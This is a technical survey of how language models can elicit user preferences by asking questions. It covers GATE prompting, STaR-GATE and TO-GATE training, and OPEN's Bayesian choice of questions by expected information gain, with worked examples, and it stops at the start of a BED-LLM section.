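# Learning what a user prefers by asking: trajectory optimisation, simpler ways of choosing questions, and response summaries

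## Why a system needs to ask about preferences

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by interacting with them. Language-model assistants need it because people leave things out of their requests. Someone who types "Can you recommend me a good book to read" has told the assistant almost nothing about which book would suit them. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) uses that request as one of the everyday tasks on which it trains a model to ask questions. One of its invented users is Reece, a semi-retired criminal profiler who writes crime noir novels and has a soft spot for classical literature. *TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2025) illustrates its method with a reader called Lucy, who likes complex worlds and scientific reasoning. Classic hard science fiction suits Lucy, while Reece would probably prefer a detective story. Both could type the same request,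 so an assistant cannot tell from the request alone which book to recommend.

Fuller requests and records of users can only partly replace asking about preferences. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) point out that people lack perfect introspection and struggle to foresee awkward cases, which limits what they can put in a request. A reader who says she enjoys tennis articles may follow the professional circuit, or she may want to improve her own serve. Records are limited too, because a new user has none and a familiar user's wishes change with the occasion. In *PrefDisco*, a benchmark of personalised answers, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) give the example of Alice, who wants precise medical terminology when she is studying for an exam but plain language in her own medical emergency.

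### Terms

A clarifying question is one the assistant asks before answering a request, to learn something the request left out. For example, the assistant could ask Lucy or Reece, "Which novel did you last enjoy, and why?" A trajectory is one whole conversation, consisting of the request and every question and answer, in order. The final response is the assistant's answer to the original request after the questions, which here is the book recommendation.

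A policy is a rule for what to ask next, given the conversation so far. In most systems of this kind, the rule is implicit in what the language model tends to produce at that point, and training the policy means changing those tendencies.

A preference profile is a separate written summary of what a user likes, which the system keeps for later use. Li, Bose and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a user's preferences about a single request. Their profile lists the attributes that matter for that request, each with a value (such as much or little jargon) and a weight, with the weights summing to one. The assistant never sees this list, but its questions have to uncover what is in it. If Lucy's weights were 0.6 for scientific rigour, 0.3 for an elaborate world and 0.1 for length, a question about length would be a poor use of her time.

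### Probability, log-probability and fine-tuning

Several of the methods score a conversation with a probability computed by a language model. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens, each given everything before it, gives the probability of the whole text.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, calculate the probability of a sentence using a very simple model that predicts each word from only the word before it. They estimate the model's probabilities from queries that people put to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley. For "I want English food", the probabilities are 0.25 for starting with "I", 0.33 for "want" after "I", 0.0011 for "English" after "want", 0.5 for "food" after "English" and 0.68 for stopping there. Their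 product, 0.000031, is the probability of the whole sentence. The same multiplication applies to a large language model, which bases each probability on far more of the preceding text.

Products like this shrink quickly as the text gets longer. A response of 400 words, each with a one-in-ten chance, has a probability of $10^{-400}$, which is too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent. Researchers therefore take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The natural log-probability is about −10.4 for the restaurant sentence and about −921 for the 400-word response. A value closer to zero means the text is more probable, and a rise of 2.3 means it is ten times as probable.

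A model can assign the same text a high probability after one conversation and a low one after another, which makes the probability useful for elicitation. Suppose a model that has read a full description of Lucy writes a recommendation for her. Andukuri and colleagues and Dou and Liu both call this kind of target text a gold response. A model given only the request will assign this text a low probability, since thousands of other recommendations would fit the request as well. The probability should rise if the model also has a conversation in which Lucy explains that she reads for the science, and rise much less if the conversation established only that she likes paperbacks. The log-probability of the gold response can therefore be used to score the conversation without a human judge. However, because the score is based on one particular text, a conversation that leads to an equally good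 recommendation of a different book could get a low score.

A model gets its probabilities from training. Aalto University's *Pre-training and Fine-tuning*, a course page, describes pre-training as the phase in which a model learns the structure and patterns of language, for large models from hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts the model to a particular task or behaviour, usually on far less text. In supervised fine-tuning the developer picks examples for the model to imitate, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal parameters so that those examples become more probable. In symbols, it minimises

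$$-\log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi$ is the model, $x$ the text so far and $y$ the text to imitate. Applied to a whole conversation, this would also teach the model to write the user's lines. Andukuri and colleagues therefore leave the user's answers out of the sum, so that the model learns only from the questions and the final response. The procedure has no opinion on whether an example deserves imitation, and much of the difference between the training methods lies in how they pick their conversations.

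### Matching the user against sparing their effort

Questions take up the user's time. Li, Tamkin and colleagues, whose framework goes by the name of generative active task elicitation (GATE), put the benefit and the burden into one formula. They represent a user's preferences as a function $f$ that takes an item, such as a book, and returns the user's judgement of it. An elicitation policy $\mathcal{E}$ interacts with the user and produces a specification $s$, for example a transcript of questions and answers. A model then predicts the user's judgements from $s$, and $\hat f(s)$ stands for its predictions. A good policy is one that minimises, on average over users and conversations,

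$$\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha \, C(s) + \beta \, A\big(f, \hat f(s)\big)\right].$$

$C$ is the effort the specification takes, which could be measured by the number of words the user typed. $A$ is the mismatch between actual and predicted judgements, such as the average gap over a set of books. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each counts.

To illustrate the balance, suppose that Reece rates books from 0 to 1, each answer takes him 15 words, and $\beta$ is 1.

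| Questions answered | Words typed | Mismatch | Total if $\alpha$ = 0.001 | Total if $\alpha$ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.315 | 0.302 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.15 | 0.195 | 0.155 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.12 | 0.240 | 0.132 |

With the higher penalty on the words he types, asking three questions is best. If typing bothers him a tenth as much, it is worth asking eight, even though the last five improve the match only slightly.

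The choice of $C$ matters because an assistant can demand less of the user by one measure and more by another. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) had 76 people describe a picture to an assistant, which could ask questions before generating a copy. People answered 2.81 questions per round with a trained assistant, compared with 4.90 with the untrained one, and got closer copies. They also finished sooner, in an average of 440 seconds instead of 534. But the trained assistant's questions were longer and so were the answers, and the average conversation grew from 194.5 words to 266.8.

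The formula also assumes that the user already has a settled $f$. That was nearly true in the picture study, because participants could look at the target image throughout. M R and colleagues acknowledge that in real requests, preferences are often uncertain or still changing. Someone who asks for "a good book" may only work out what they want while answering the questions.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues do not optimise their formula directly, so it is best read as a statement of the goal. In their experiments, they give each method five minutes with the user and compare how accurate the resulting predictions are.

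### What to ask, when to stop, what to do with the answers

Any system that pursues this goal has to decide what to ask, when to stop asking and what to do with the answers. M R and colleagues separate these decisions by giving one model three instructions, one for asking a question, one for deciding whether to ask another and one for composing the result.

For the choice of question they start from an older idea in decision theory, the value of information, and cite Eric Horvitz's work of 1999 on interfaces and Craig Boutilier's of 2002 on preference elicitation. The value of asking question $a$ after conversation $h$ is

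$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_{y} \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\Big] - \max_{y} \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h],$$

where $o$ is the user's answer, $y$ a possible final response and $U(y)$ its usefulness to this user. The left-hand term is how well the assistant can expect to do once it has the answer, and the right-hand term is how well it can do without asking. Say the assistant thinks it equally likely that it is talking to Lucy or to Reece, and that the right book is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Guessing gets it 0.5. Asking about favourite genres gets it 1, so that question is worth 0.5. Asking "hardback or paperback?" is worth nothing if the answer gives no hint about genre.

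The assistant learns something about the user from the hardback question, but nothing that helps it choose a title. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), another benchmark, introduces the problem through the game of twenty questions. The comparison is apt except that any answer that rules out half of the remaining objects is progress in the game, while an answer helps with a recommendation only if it changes what the assistant should recommend.

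Valuing questions one at a time can miss a question that is worth little alone but leads to a valuable one, a weakness that M R and colleagues also trace to Boutilier. The answer to "Do you mostly read fiction?" barely narrows the choice of books, but it determines whether to ask next about favourite novelists or favourite subjects. This is the main argument for judging questions by the whole trajectory.

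Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that language models seldom ask for clarification by default. They gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 had more than one reasonable reading ("Who was the president?" with no year). Direct answers typically made up over 95% of responses, and even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, however, most models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. This somewhat overstates their ability to recognise ambiguity, since many also called clear questions ambiguous. The models were also old by 2026 (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest), and the prompt told them to answer.

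Newer systems behave similarly. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) covers deep research agents, which search many sources and write a report, including GPT-5.4 with tools. Every agent most often answered an incomplete query without acknowledging the gap. When an agent did acknowledge it, it usually stated an assumption and carried on. Su and Cardie suspect this comes from training, since a model has little incentive to express uncertainty if human raters reward answers that look helpful.

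But asking more questions does not always help. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks with simulated users, found that performance often levelled off or fell as models asked more questions, partly because the extra answers filled the model's context with irrelevant material. A model trained to ask about relevant things that users could actually answer matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Deciding when to stop seems to be a separate skill. When M R and colleagues let their trained assistants choose when to stop with simulated users, the assistants asked too little and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the missing details than they did with a fixed number of questions. Their training had always fixed the number of questions, so they had no practice at choosing when to stop.

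A system can use the answers in a final response, a preference profile, or both, but asking can leave a user worse off than not asking. Li, Bose and colleagues tested 21 models with simulated users. The models could ask up to five questions and asked 1.42 on average. In 29.0% of cases, the attempt to personalise produced a response that matched the user's preferences less well than a generic one. This figure does not distinguish bad questions from bad use of good answers.

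GATE takes the simplest approach to these decisions by prompting an existing language model to ask questions. OPEN and BED-LLM choose each question by expected information gain, which is how much its answer should reduce uncertainty about the user. STaR-GATE simulates ten conversations for each pairing of user and request, then fine-tunes the model on the one that makes the gold response most probable. TO-GATE also uses the worst of the ten and trains with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better of two outputs more likely and the worse one less likely. Other methods reward a question by how the rest of the conversation turns out, measured, for example, by the share of missing details the assistant recovers. Still other systems turn what they learn about the user into a written preference profile.

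## GATE: prompting a language model to ask questions

The simplest way to make a language model ask about preferences is to instruct it to do so. In GATE, Li, Tamkin and colleagues prompt a model with a description of the task and a transcript of the questions and answers so far, and instruct it to write the next question. After the user answers, the model writes another question using the updated transcript. This process involves no training and does not calculate how useful a question would be. The quality of the questions depends on the model's existing knowledge and the wording of the prompt.

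GATE first appeared in 2023 and was published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. STaR-GATE and TO-GATE take their names from it, but both train the model that asks the questions instead of only prompting it.

### The grid and the three kinds of question

Li, Tamkin and colleagues classify ways of telling a machine what someone wants by whether the user judges examples or writes freely, and by whether the queries change in response to earlier answers.

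| | Passive | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Supervised learning | Pool-based active learning |
| Free text | Written prompt | GATE |

Suppose a system has to learn Lucy's taste in books. In supervised learning, she rates a batch of titles and the system fits a model to her ratings. In pool-based active learning, the system chooses which title from a fixed pool to show her next, based on how informative her rating would be. With a written prompt, she describes her taste in a paragraph and the system works from that. Ratings are easy to give, but they don't show whether Lucy liked a novel for its physics or its heroine. A paragraph can explain that, but she has to think of everything relevant by herself. With GATE, she can write freely and the system helps her work out what to cover.

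The model can ask in three ways. In one, which the authors call generative active learning, it invents a case for the user to judge. For article recommendation, GPT-4 made up an article called "The Art of Fusion Cuisine" and asked whether the user would be interested in it. Such a case is concrete and may raise a situation the user had not considered.

The language model can also ask yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" One answer covers a whole category of articles and takes little effort. The model can also ask open-ended questions, such as which hobbies the user enjoys and why. These can bring out the most information per question, but they can also be too broad or too hard to answer.

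The three types limit the model more than the user, who can always reply at length. One participant judged a case about stealing bread from a large corporation to feed a family. The participant replied that stealing to feed the family would probably be fine but stealing to get back at the corporation would not, a distinction that a yes-or-no label would have lost.

The prompts are short instructions to generate the question or case that will reveal the most beyond what the transcript already covers, and to address different aspects from before. Questions should also be "bite-sized" and free of unexplained jargon. The prompt for articles also includes instructions to favour breadth over depth and not to assume that any answer is complete.

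Li, Tamkin and colleagues first let users converse freely with the model, but it sometimes became repetitive or incoherent, or followed the user's latest remark and lost track of the main task. Restricting it to one type of question reduced these problems. In the final set-up, the model writes only one question at a time, and the researchers warn participants in the instructions that the chatbot cannot respond to follow-up questions, so the exchange is more like a questionnaire written as it goes along than a conversation.

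### How the study worked

To test GATE, the team recruited 388 people, mostly through the online platform Prolific, and preregistered the experiments by filing their analysis plan in advance. Each person used one elicitation method in one of three domains for up to five minutes, then judged a set of test cases that neither the person nor the model had seen during elicitation. GPT-4 predicted those judgements from the elicitation transcript.

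For article recommendation, participants saw the source, title and a short description of 16 articles from popular newspapers and magazines, and said whether they would like to read each one. In the moral domain, they decided whether stealing a loaf of bread was acceptable in 28 situations. In the third domain, they judged whether 54 strings of text looked like well-formed email addresses. This domain was about people's intuitions, and the official standard for addresses was used only as a source of varied test cases.

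In all three domains, one baseline had people write a description of their preferences. The other two baselines needed a large pool of real examples, which the team had only for news articles. One showed people random articles to label. The other, pool-based active learning, sorted the articles into 15 clusters by similarity and took an article from each cluster in turn, so that the labels would cover varied topics.

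| Method | Articles | Stealing bread | Email addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised labelling | 30 | – | – |
| Pool-based active learning | 31 | – | – |
| User-written prompt | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| GATE, generated cases | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| GATE, yes-or-no questions | 31 | 30 | 19 |
| GATE, open-ended questions | 31 | 31 | 19 |
| Total participants | 183 | 121 | 84 |

GPT-4 expressed each prediction as a probability that the person would say yes. If it gave 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no. The authors call this score *p*(correct). They preferred probabilities to yes-or-no predictions because in pilot runs the model tended to give the same answer for the whole test set.

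The main measure also rewards speed. The team recalculated *p*(correct) after each minute of the conversation, plotted its improvement over a prediction made without any conversation, and took the area under the curve. Suppose one method's improvement is 0.08 after the first minute and stays at 0.10 from the second minute on, while another's grows by 0.02 a minute. Both reach 0.10 after five minutes, but the area is 0.43 for the first method and 0.25 for the second.

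GATE's evaluation tests how much a transcript reveals about someone's judgements, but its predictor never writes a final response to a request, as an assistant must. A transcript could be good for predicting verdicts on 16 articles and still not contain enough information for an assistant to choose a single book to recommend.

Elicitation would also be pointless in a domain where everyone agrees. The team measured disagreement by the entropy of the answers to each test case, which is 0 bits if everyone answers alike and 1 bit if they split evenly. The average was 0.77 bits, about the same as for a 77–23 split, so there was plenty to learn by asking.

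### Where GATE won and where it tied

All three kinds of question gave better results than having no conversation in all three domains. The improvement was statistically significant for every kind of question in two of the domains, but only for generated cases in the email domain.

Open-ended questions did best against the other methods. In article recommendation, they significantly outperformed written prompts, supervised labelling and pool-based active learning. In the email address domain, they also outperformed written prompts. In the moral domain, they only matched written prompts, and none of GATE's three variants had a significant advantage. The article plots the size of each gain in a bar chart and discusses the comparisons in terms of significance, so its claims about which method did better are firmer than its claims about how much better.

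The email result is weaker than it sounds, because the written prompts GATE was compared with left the model's predictions slightly worse than no information at all. This was partly because people's stated rules did not match their judgements. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk but later accepted one ending in .edu. Open-ended questions did better than the written prompts, but with 19 participants their improvement over no conversation was not significant.

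The methods may have tied in the moral domain because a paragraph is enough to cover when someone may steal bread. This fits the ratings from people who had written a description, who scored how well it covered their preferences, from 1 to 7, before and after seeing the test cases. The average fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles, but only from 5.4 to 4.8 for bread. People overestimated their descriptions in both domains, but much less in the narrower one. The authors do not offer this explanation. With about 30 people per group, the study could also have missed a modest advantage.

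It is less clear which kind of question is best than whether to ask at all. The 2023 version of the paper singled out yes-or-no questions because they improved on written prompts in every domain, whereas the ICLR version ranks open-ended questions first. The number of participants in each group is the same in both versions. In the earlier version, a GATE method improved on written prompts in six out of ten comparisons for accuracy alone, and in seven out of ten when speed was also counted.

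The advantage also depends on the measure. GATE's methods still generally did better on *p*(correct) at the end of the five minutes, but the differences were not always significant. Much of their benefit seems to come from getting useful information early. The gains were smaller and the results noisier on another measure, which depends only on whether the model ranks accepted cases above rejected ones, not on the exact probabilities.

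The results also changed when the team gave the same transcripts to GPT-4o, a newer predictor. Open-ended questions kept their significant lead for articles but fell behind for email addresses. The authors attribute this to GPT-4o being more easily misled by noisy answers. In their example, a user answered "no" when asked whether an address should contain at least one period after the @ sign, then accepted "user@domain.edu". GPT-4o had predicted that the user would reject the address, and GPT-4 had not. But the user may have been consistent, since "no" could mean that a period is not required. If so, the problem was that the one-word answer was ambiguous, and a follow-up question would have clarified it.

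### Effort and side effects

Participants rated how mentally demanding their method was on a scale from 1 to 7. They found answering GATE's questions no more demanding than writing a description, and generally less so. Labelling cases and answering yes-or-no questions were the easiest. Open-ended questions did best at prediction in the ICLR version but were not among the easiest to answer, so choosing a question type, like choosing how many questions to ask, means weighing a closer match to the user's preferences against the user's effort. Each group tried and rated only one method, and the wording differed slightly, with one group rating "writing your answer" and the others "interacting with the chatbot".

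People also rated how much the chatbot had raised considerations that were new to them. GATE scored higher on this for bread and email addresses than for articles, perhaps because most people already know roughly what they like to read, while few have thought about unusual email addresses.

Questions that bring up new considerations might also change the preferences they are supposed to measure. The team checked this by comparing how often people said yes to each test case after GATE and after writing a description, and found no shift. The check would catch questions that pushed everyone in the same direction, but it would miss those that pushed people in opposite directions, because the changes would cancel out in the averages.

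All the participants spoke English, and the authors report that all were from the United States. The team also ran a version with GPT-4 playing invented people. Its results tracked the human ones for articles and email addresses but not for moral judgements. This matters for any method that learns from simulated users, such as Andukuri and colleagues' STaR-GATE.

### Repetition, stopping and relevance

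Prompting takes little compute and works with any model that can follow instructions, so it is a sensible baseline for more elaborate methods. However, telling a model to ask good questions does not guarantee that it will. Li, Tamkin and colleagues told the model to explore something new with every question, but their system did not check whether it had.

Repetition is the easiest failure to see. The team reran part of the article experiment with Mixtral, one of the strongest open models in early 2024. On average Mixtral did about as well as GPT-4, but it tended to keep asking about the first interest a user mentioned. When one participant said they loved post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral asked about articles on societal collapse, then emergency planning, then food storage and water purification, and was still on the theme more than ten turns later. When the user finally asked to talk about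 running instead, Mixtral's next question was about running as a way of building resilience, "either in a post-apocalyptic scenario or in real-world emergency preparedness".

Each of those questions was worded differently, so a rule against repeating questions would not have helped. The prompt had also explicitly asked for breadth. Current models may well follow such an instruction better than Mixtral did, but this has to be tested for each model and prompt. Other prompted systems add more structure. For example, Hahn and co-workers' agents for image generation, described by M R and colleagues, keep an editable graph of their beliefs about the picture and follow written principles such as avoiding redundant questions. The graph records what is still uncertain, but the principles are still instructions that the model may not follow.

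In GATE's study, the chatbot stopped asking questions after five minutes, whatever it had learned by then. The authors conclude from the final scores that GATE's methods learn quickly and then stagnate, and that further interaction after that may not be worthwhile. A timer cannot detect when learning stagnates, which will happen at different times for different people. Reece might say everything that matters in his first answer, while someone with wider tastes might still be revealing new preferences when the time runs out.

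CLAM, another prompted system that M R and colleagues discuss, has a model classify the request as ambiguous or clear at the start of the conversation, and asks a question only if the request is ambiguous. This spares users some pointless questions, but it relies on the model to classify ambiguity correctly and does not determine when a longer exchange should end. A third system, A-MPQC, adjusts how much effort it requires from users by switching between free-response, multiple-choice and yes-or-no formats as they answer or reject its questions. In GATE, the experimenter picks one format and the model uses it throughout.

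Relevance is the hardest to control, because a question can be new, clear and easy to answer and still not matter to this user. In tests by Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), reported in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, a system had five questions and could ask about 15 aspects of a response, such as its level of detail. A typical user cared about only two to four of them. If three matter and the system chooses at random, it can expect to ask about only one of the three. Bose and colleagues deliberately made the task harder by removing the aspects that come up most often, and a language model should choose better than chance. Still, they cite PrefDisco, where attempts to personalise often backfired, as evidence that strong models ask poorly even when explicitly told to ask.

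Relevance also depends on how the answers will be used. GATE's instruction to favour breadth makes sense for predicting someone's interest in 16 assorted articles, but it could be wrong for recommending a single book. If Reece says he writes crime noir, the useful next question is probably which crime novels he admires, but a model aiming for breadth might ask about cookery. Someone has to choose the balance of breadth and depth for each task and write it into the prompt.

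One alternative is to train the model to order its questions well. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, start from a complete user profile, generate questions and answers about it, and then remove the answers step by step. They train a model to reverse this process by asking for the missing information. They report that the trained model is much better at asking funnel questions, which start broad and become more specific.

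Another approach is to keep the model as it is and calculate which question to ask. GATE doesn't explicitly represent the model's uncertainty about the user, so it has no measure for comparing candidate questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues name explicit measures of uncertainty as a next step. All four of them also co-wrote *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024), which introduces OPEN, a system that chooses questions by expected information gain, and compares it with open-ended prompting.

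## OPEN and BED-LLM: choosing each question by expected information gain

GATE relies on a prompted model's judgement to choose each question. OPEN and BED-LLM instead score candidate questions and ask the one with the highest expected information gain, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the user. Handa and colleagues take this measure from the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed it in 1956 for judging experiments. In preference elicitation, the question is the experiment and the user's answer is the result.

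To calculate the score, a system needs a set of possible users, a probability for each, and a prediction of how each would answer. OPEN and BED-LLM both use a language model to build this picture of the user, but OPEN represents the user as ten numbers, while BED-LLM uses descriptions in ordinary text.

### Entropy and expected information gain

Entropy measures uncertainty. If an unknown quantity $\theta$ takes each of its possible values with probability $p(\theta)$, its entropy is

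$$H[\theta] = -\sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\,\log_2 p(\theta).$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is 0 when one value is certain, 1 bit when two values are equally likely and 2 bits when four are. If a system assigns a 90% probability to the user being Lucy and 10% to the user being Reece, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain.

The expected information gain of a question $x$ is the uncertainty about the user now, minus the average uncertainty that will remain after the answer $y$:

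$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[\theta \mid y, x]\big].$$

The same quantity has another form, with the user and the answer swapped:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[y \mid x] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid \theta, x]\big].$$

This is the uncertainty about the answer, minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the system already knew the user's preferences. The two forms are equal because the answer and the preferences provide the same amount of information about each other.

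Suppose a system thinks the user is equally likely to be Lucy or Reece, so it starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. It considers asking, "Do you enjoy detective stories?" It predicts that Reece would certainly say yes and that Lucy would say yes half the time, so it expects a yes 75% of the time. After a yes, the odds are two to one that the user is Reece, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. After a no, the user must be Lucy, so no uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.69 bits, and the expected gain is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 bits. The other form gives the same result. A 75–25 split between answers has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Reece's answer has an entropy of 0 bits and Lucy's has 1 bit, which average to 0.50 bits, so the expected gain is 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits.

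The form with the answers also shows that a yes-or-no question can gain at most 1 bit, because a yes-or-no answer has at most 1 bit of uncertainty.

### Five questions about a famous man

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the calculation with a game of Twenty Questions in which the system has to identify a famous person. The system has already learned that the person is male and was born in the 20th century. Its remaining candidates include Barack Obama, Steve Irwin, Banksy and Elvis Presley, and it has five questions to choose from. The figures are made up.

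| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Average uncertainty given the person | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Antarctica? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Born in the 19th century? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Prefers thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The Antarctica question is uninformative because the answer would be no for every candidate, and the 19th-century question is uninformative because the system already knows the answer. "European?" is the best question. Its 0.97 bits correspond to a split of about 60–40 among the candidates, and for any particular candidate the answer is nearly certain. The system is almost as unsure of the answer to the metal question, but it would still be unsure if it knew the person was Barack Obama, so the answer would tell it almost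 nothing about who the person is.

Several earlier systems left out the subtraction. They assumed that each candidate would give one definite answer, which makes the third column zero and leaves only the uncertainty about the answer. On that score the metal question gets 0.89 and nearly ties with "European?". The mistake matters more for preferences than for famous people, because a description of someone's taste rarely determines how they will answer. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of asking people about their favourite ice cream to recommend films. The answers vary widely but reveal nothing about taste in films.

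The score also depends on what $\theta$ stands for. The question "hardback or paperback?" scores above zero if $\theta$ is a full description of the reader, but zero if $\theta$ is the title that would suit the reader best. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that, for a system that clarifies requests for code, $\theta$ could be the program's output instead of its text, since the system doesn't need to distinguish between programs that do the same job.

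### OPEN: a user as ten numbers

OPEN works in six steps: it lists features, sets initial beliefs about the user, selects a question, puts it into words, updates the beliefs and predicts the user's choices. Handa and colleagues used GPT-4 wherever the system needed a language model and tried OPEN on recommending news articles.

GPT-4 first lists ten features that might affect which article someone reads, such as whether it discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. OPEN then represents the user by one weight per feature, positive for topics the user likes and negative for topics they dislike. An article's appeal is the sum of its feature values, each multiplied by its weight.

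OPEN's initial belief about each weight is a normal distribution centred on zero, which is wider for features that GPT-4 ranks higher. If GPT-4 puts politics at the top, OPEN assumes that the user probably has strong feelings about politics, whether positive or negative.

OPEN chooses each question from a set of comparisons between two imaginary articles, each with exactly two of the ten features. There are 45 such articles and therefore 990 pairs. OPEN picks the pair with the highest expected information gain, and GPT-4 turns it into a question, such as whether the user would prefer an article about science and travel or one about politics and food. GPT-4 also writes a title and a one-sentence description for each article, so that the user has something concrete to judge.

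OPEN predicts the answer with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options that dates from 1952. The probability that a user with weights $\theta$ prefers article $a$ to article $b$ is

$$p(a \succ b \mid \theta) = \sigma\big(\theta\cdot\phi(a) - \theta\cdot\phi(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\phi(a)$ is the list of the article's feature values. If both articles have the same appeal, the probability is 0.5. If $a$ leads by 1 it is 0.73, and if $a$ leads by 2 it is 0.88. The model therefore leaves room for people to choose against their usual taste now and then, especially when the options are close.

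The exact beliefs after each answer are too hard to compute, so OPEN approximates them with a particle filter, which is a large collection of sample users. Handa and colleagues call these samples personas, but each is just a list of ten weights. After each answer, OPEN gives more importance to the sample users who were likely to give that answer, fits a normal distribution to the result and draws a new collection from it.

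Suppose there are only two samples, equally probable at first. In the first, the article on science and travel scores 2 higher than the one on politics and food, so this user would choose it with probability 0.88. In the second, it scores 1 lower, so the probability is 0.27. The expected information gain of the comparison is 0.30 bits. If the real user picks science and travel, the first sample's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.77.

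Finally, OPEN predicts which of two real articles the user will prefer. GPT-4 rates both articles on the ten features, and OPEN chooses the one with the higher probability of being preferred, averaged over its samples.

### What happened when people used OPEN

Handa and colleagues recruited between 39 and 48 people per condition through Prolific. Each person answered questions for up to five minutes, then read the headlines and openings of 30 *New York Times* articles, arranged in 15 pairs, and chose one from each pair. The researchers varied where the questions came from and what made the predictions.

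| Questions | Predictions | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs chosen by OPEN | OPEN | 44 |
| Pairs written by GPT-4 | OPEN | 48 |
| Pairs chosen by OPEN, shown as lists of feature values | OPEN | 39 |
| Pairs chosen by OPEN | GPT-4 | 44 |
| Pairs written by GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 41 |
| Open-ended questions written by GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 39 |

Handa and colleagues measure time-integrated delta accuracy. Like the measure in GATE's study, it is the area under a curve of improvement over time, but here the improvement is in the share of the 15 pairs that the system predicted correctly. They report the scores in a bar chart with standard errors, which makes the order of the methods clearer than the size of the differences between them.

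OPEN's predictions scored better when it had selected the pairs than when GPT-4 had written them, so its choice of questions helped. Its way of keeping track of the user also helped. Given OPEN's questions, OPEN's weights predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from the transcript.

But when GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions, which nobody had optimised, far outperformed both kinds of pairwise question, including the pairs OPEN had selected as informative. Handa and colleagues explain that a language model benefits from not being limited to one type of question. The complete OPEN system still came out ahead because, they say, the benefit of its predictor outweighs this advantage. Since the predictor cannot use open-ended answers, they suggest finding a way to combine it with open-ended questions.

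The 1-bit limit probably accounts for part of this result. A choice between two articles can never reveal more than 1 bit, however well the system selects the pair, while a sentence about someone's hobbies can rule out far more possibilities. Calculating expected information gain requires a short list of possible answers that the system can go through one by one. OPEN therefore gives the user only two options, and so misses much of what people could tell it.

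In *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) timed 408 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers as they ranked New York hotels. Ranking took about 5.3 seconds per hotel, so comparing two takes about 11 seconds and ordering ten takes about 53. Ten hotels have 3,628,800 possible orders, so a full ranking can carry up to 21.8 bits, while a comparison of two can carry at most one. Per second, the ranking's limit is more than four times as high. The real difference in information about the user is probably smaller, because the top of someone's ranking makes the rest easier to guess.

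Zhao and colleagues divide each question's expected information gain by the effort of answering it, and ask the question with the highest ratio. In their simulations, one common measure of information almost always led the system to ask for a full ranking. OPEN and BED-LLM don't account for the user's effort when they choose a question, and dividing by it is a simple way to do so. The ratio could also provide a stopping rule, such as ending the conversation when no question is worth the user's time. OPEN's study used a time limit instead, and BED-LLM's preference test used a fixed number of questions.

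Handa and colleagues also tested whether OPEN needs a language model to phrase its questions. In one condition, people saw the selected comparison as a row of feature values and had to interpret it themselves. Scores were significantly worse, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused". When the questions were in plain language, people found OPEN no more mentally demanding than the other methods. Some of those who answered GPT-4's open-ended questions complained of repetition, and one felt that the chatbot followed its own "agenda" and missed much of what they had written.

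The precise weights mattered. At the end of the study, participants ranked the ten features by importance, but these rankings predicted their test choices poorly. OPEN's results also got worse when the researchers kept only the order of its features and discarded the weights. People may be able to say that they care more about science than about travel but not how much more, and a series of comparisons can recover the size of the difference.

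OPEN can only learn about features on its list. All ten in the study were topics, such as food and cooking or business and finance, so OPEN could not learn that someone prefers short articles or avoids opinion pieces. Because it adds up the weights, it also cannot represent someone who likes science and politics but dislikes articles that mix the two. But the user's profile is easy to inspect, and predictions take very little computation once the language model has rated the articles.

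### BED-LLM: possible users in ordinary text

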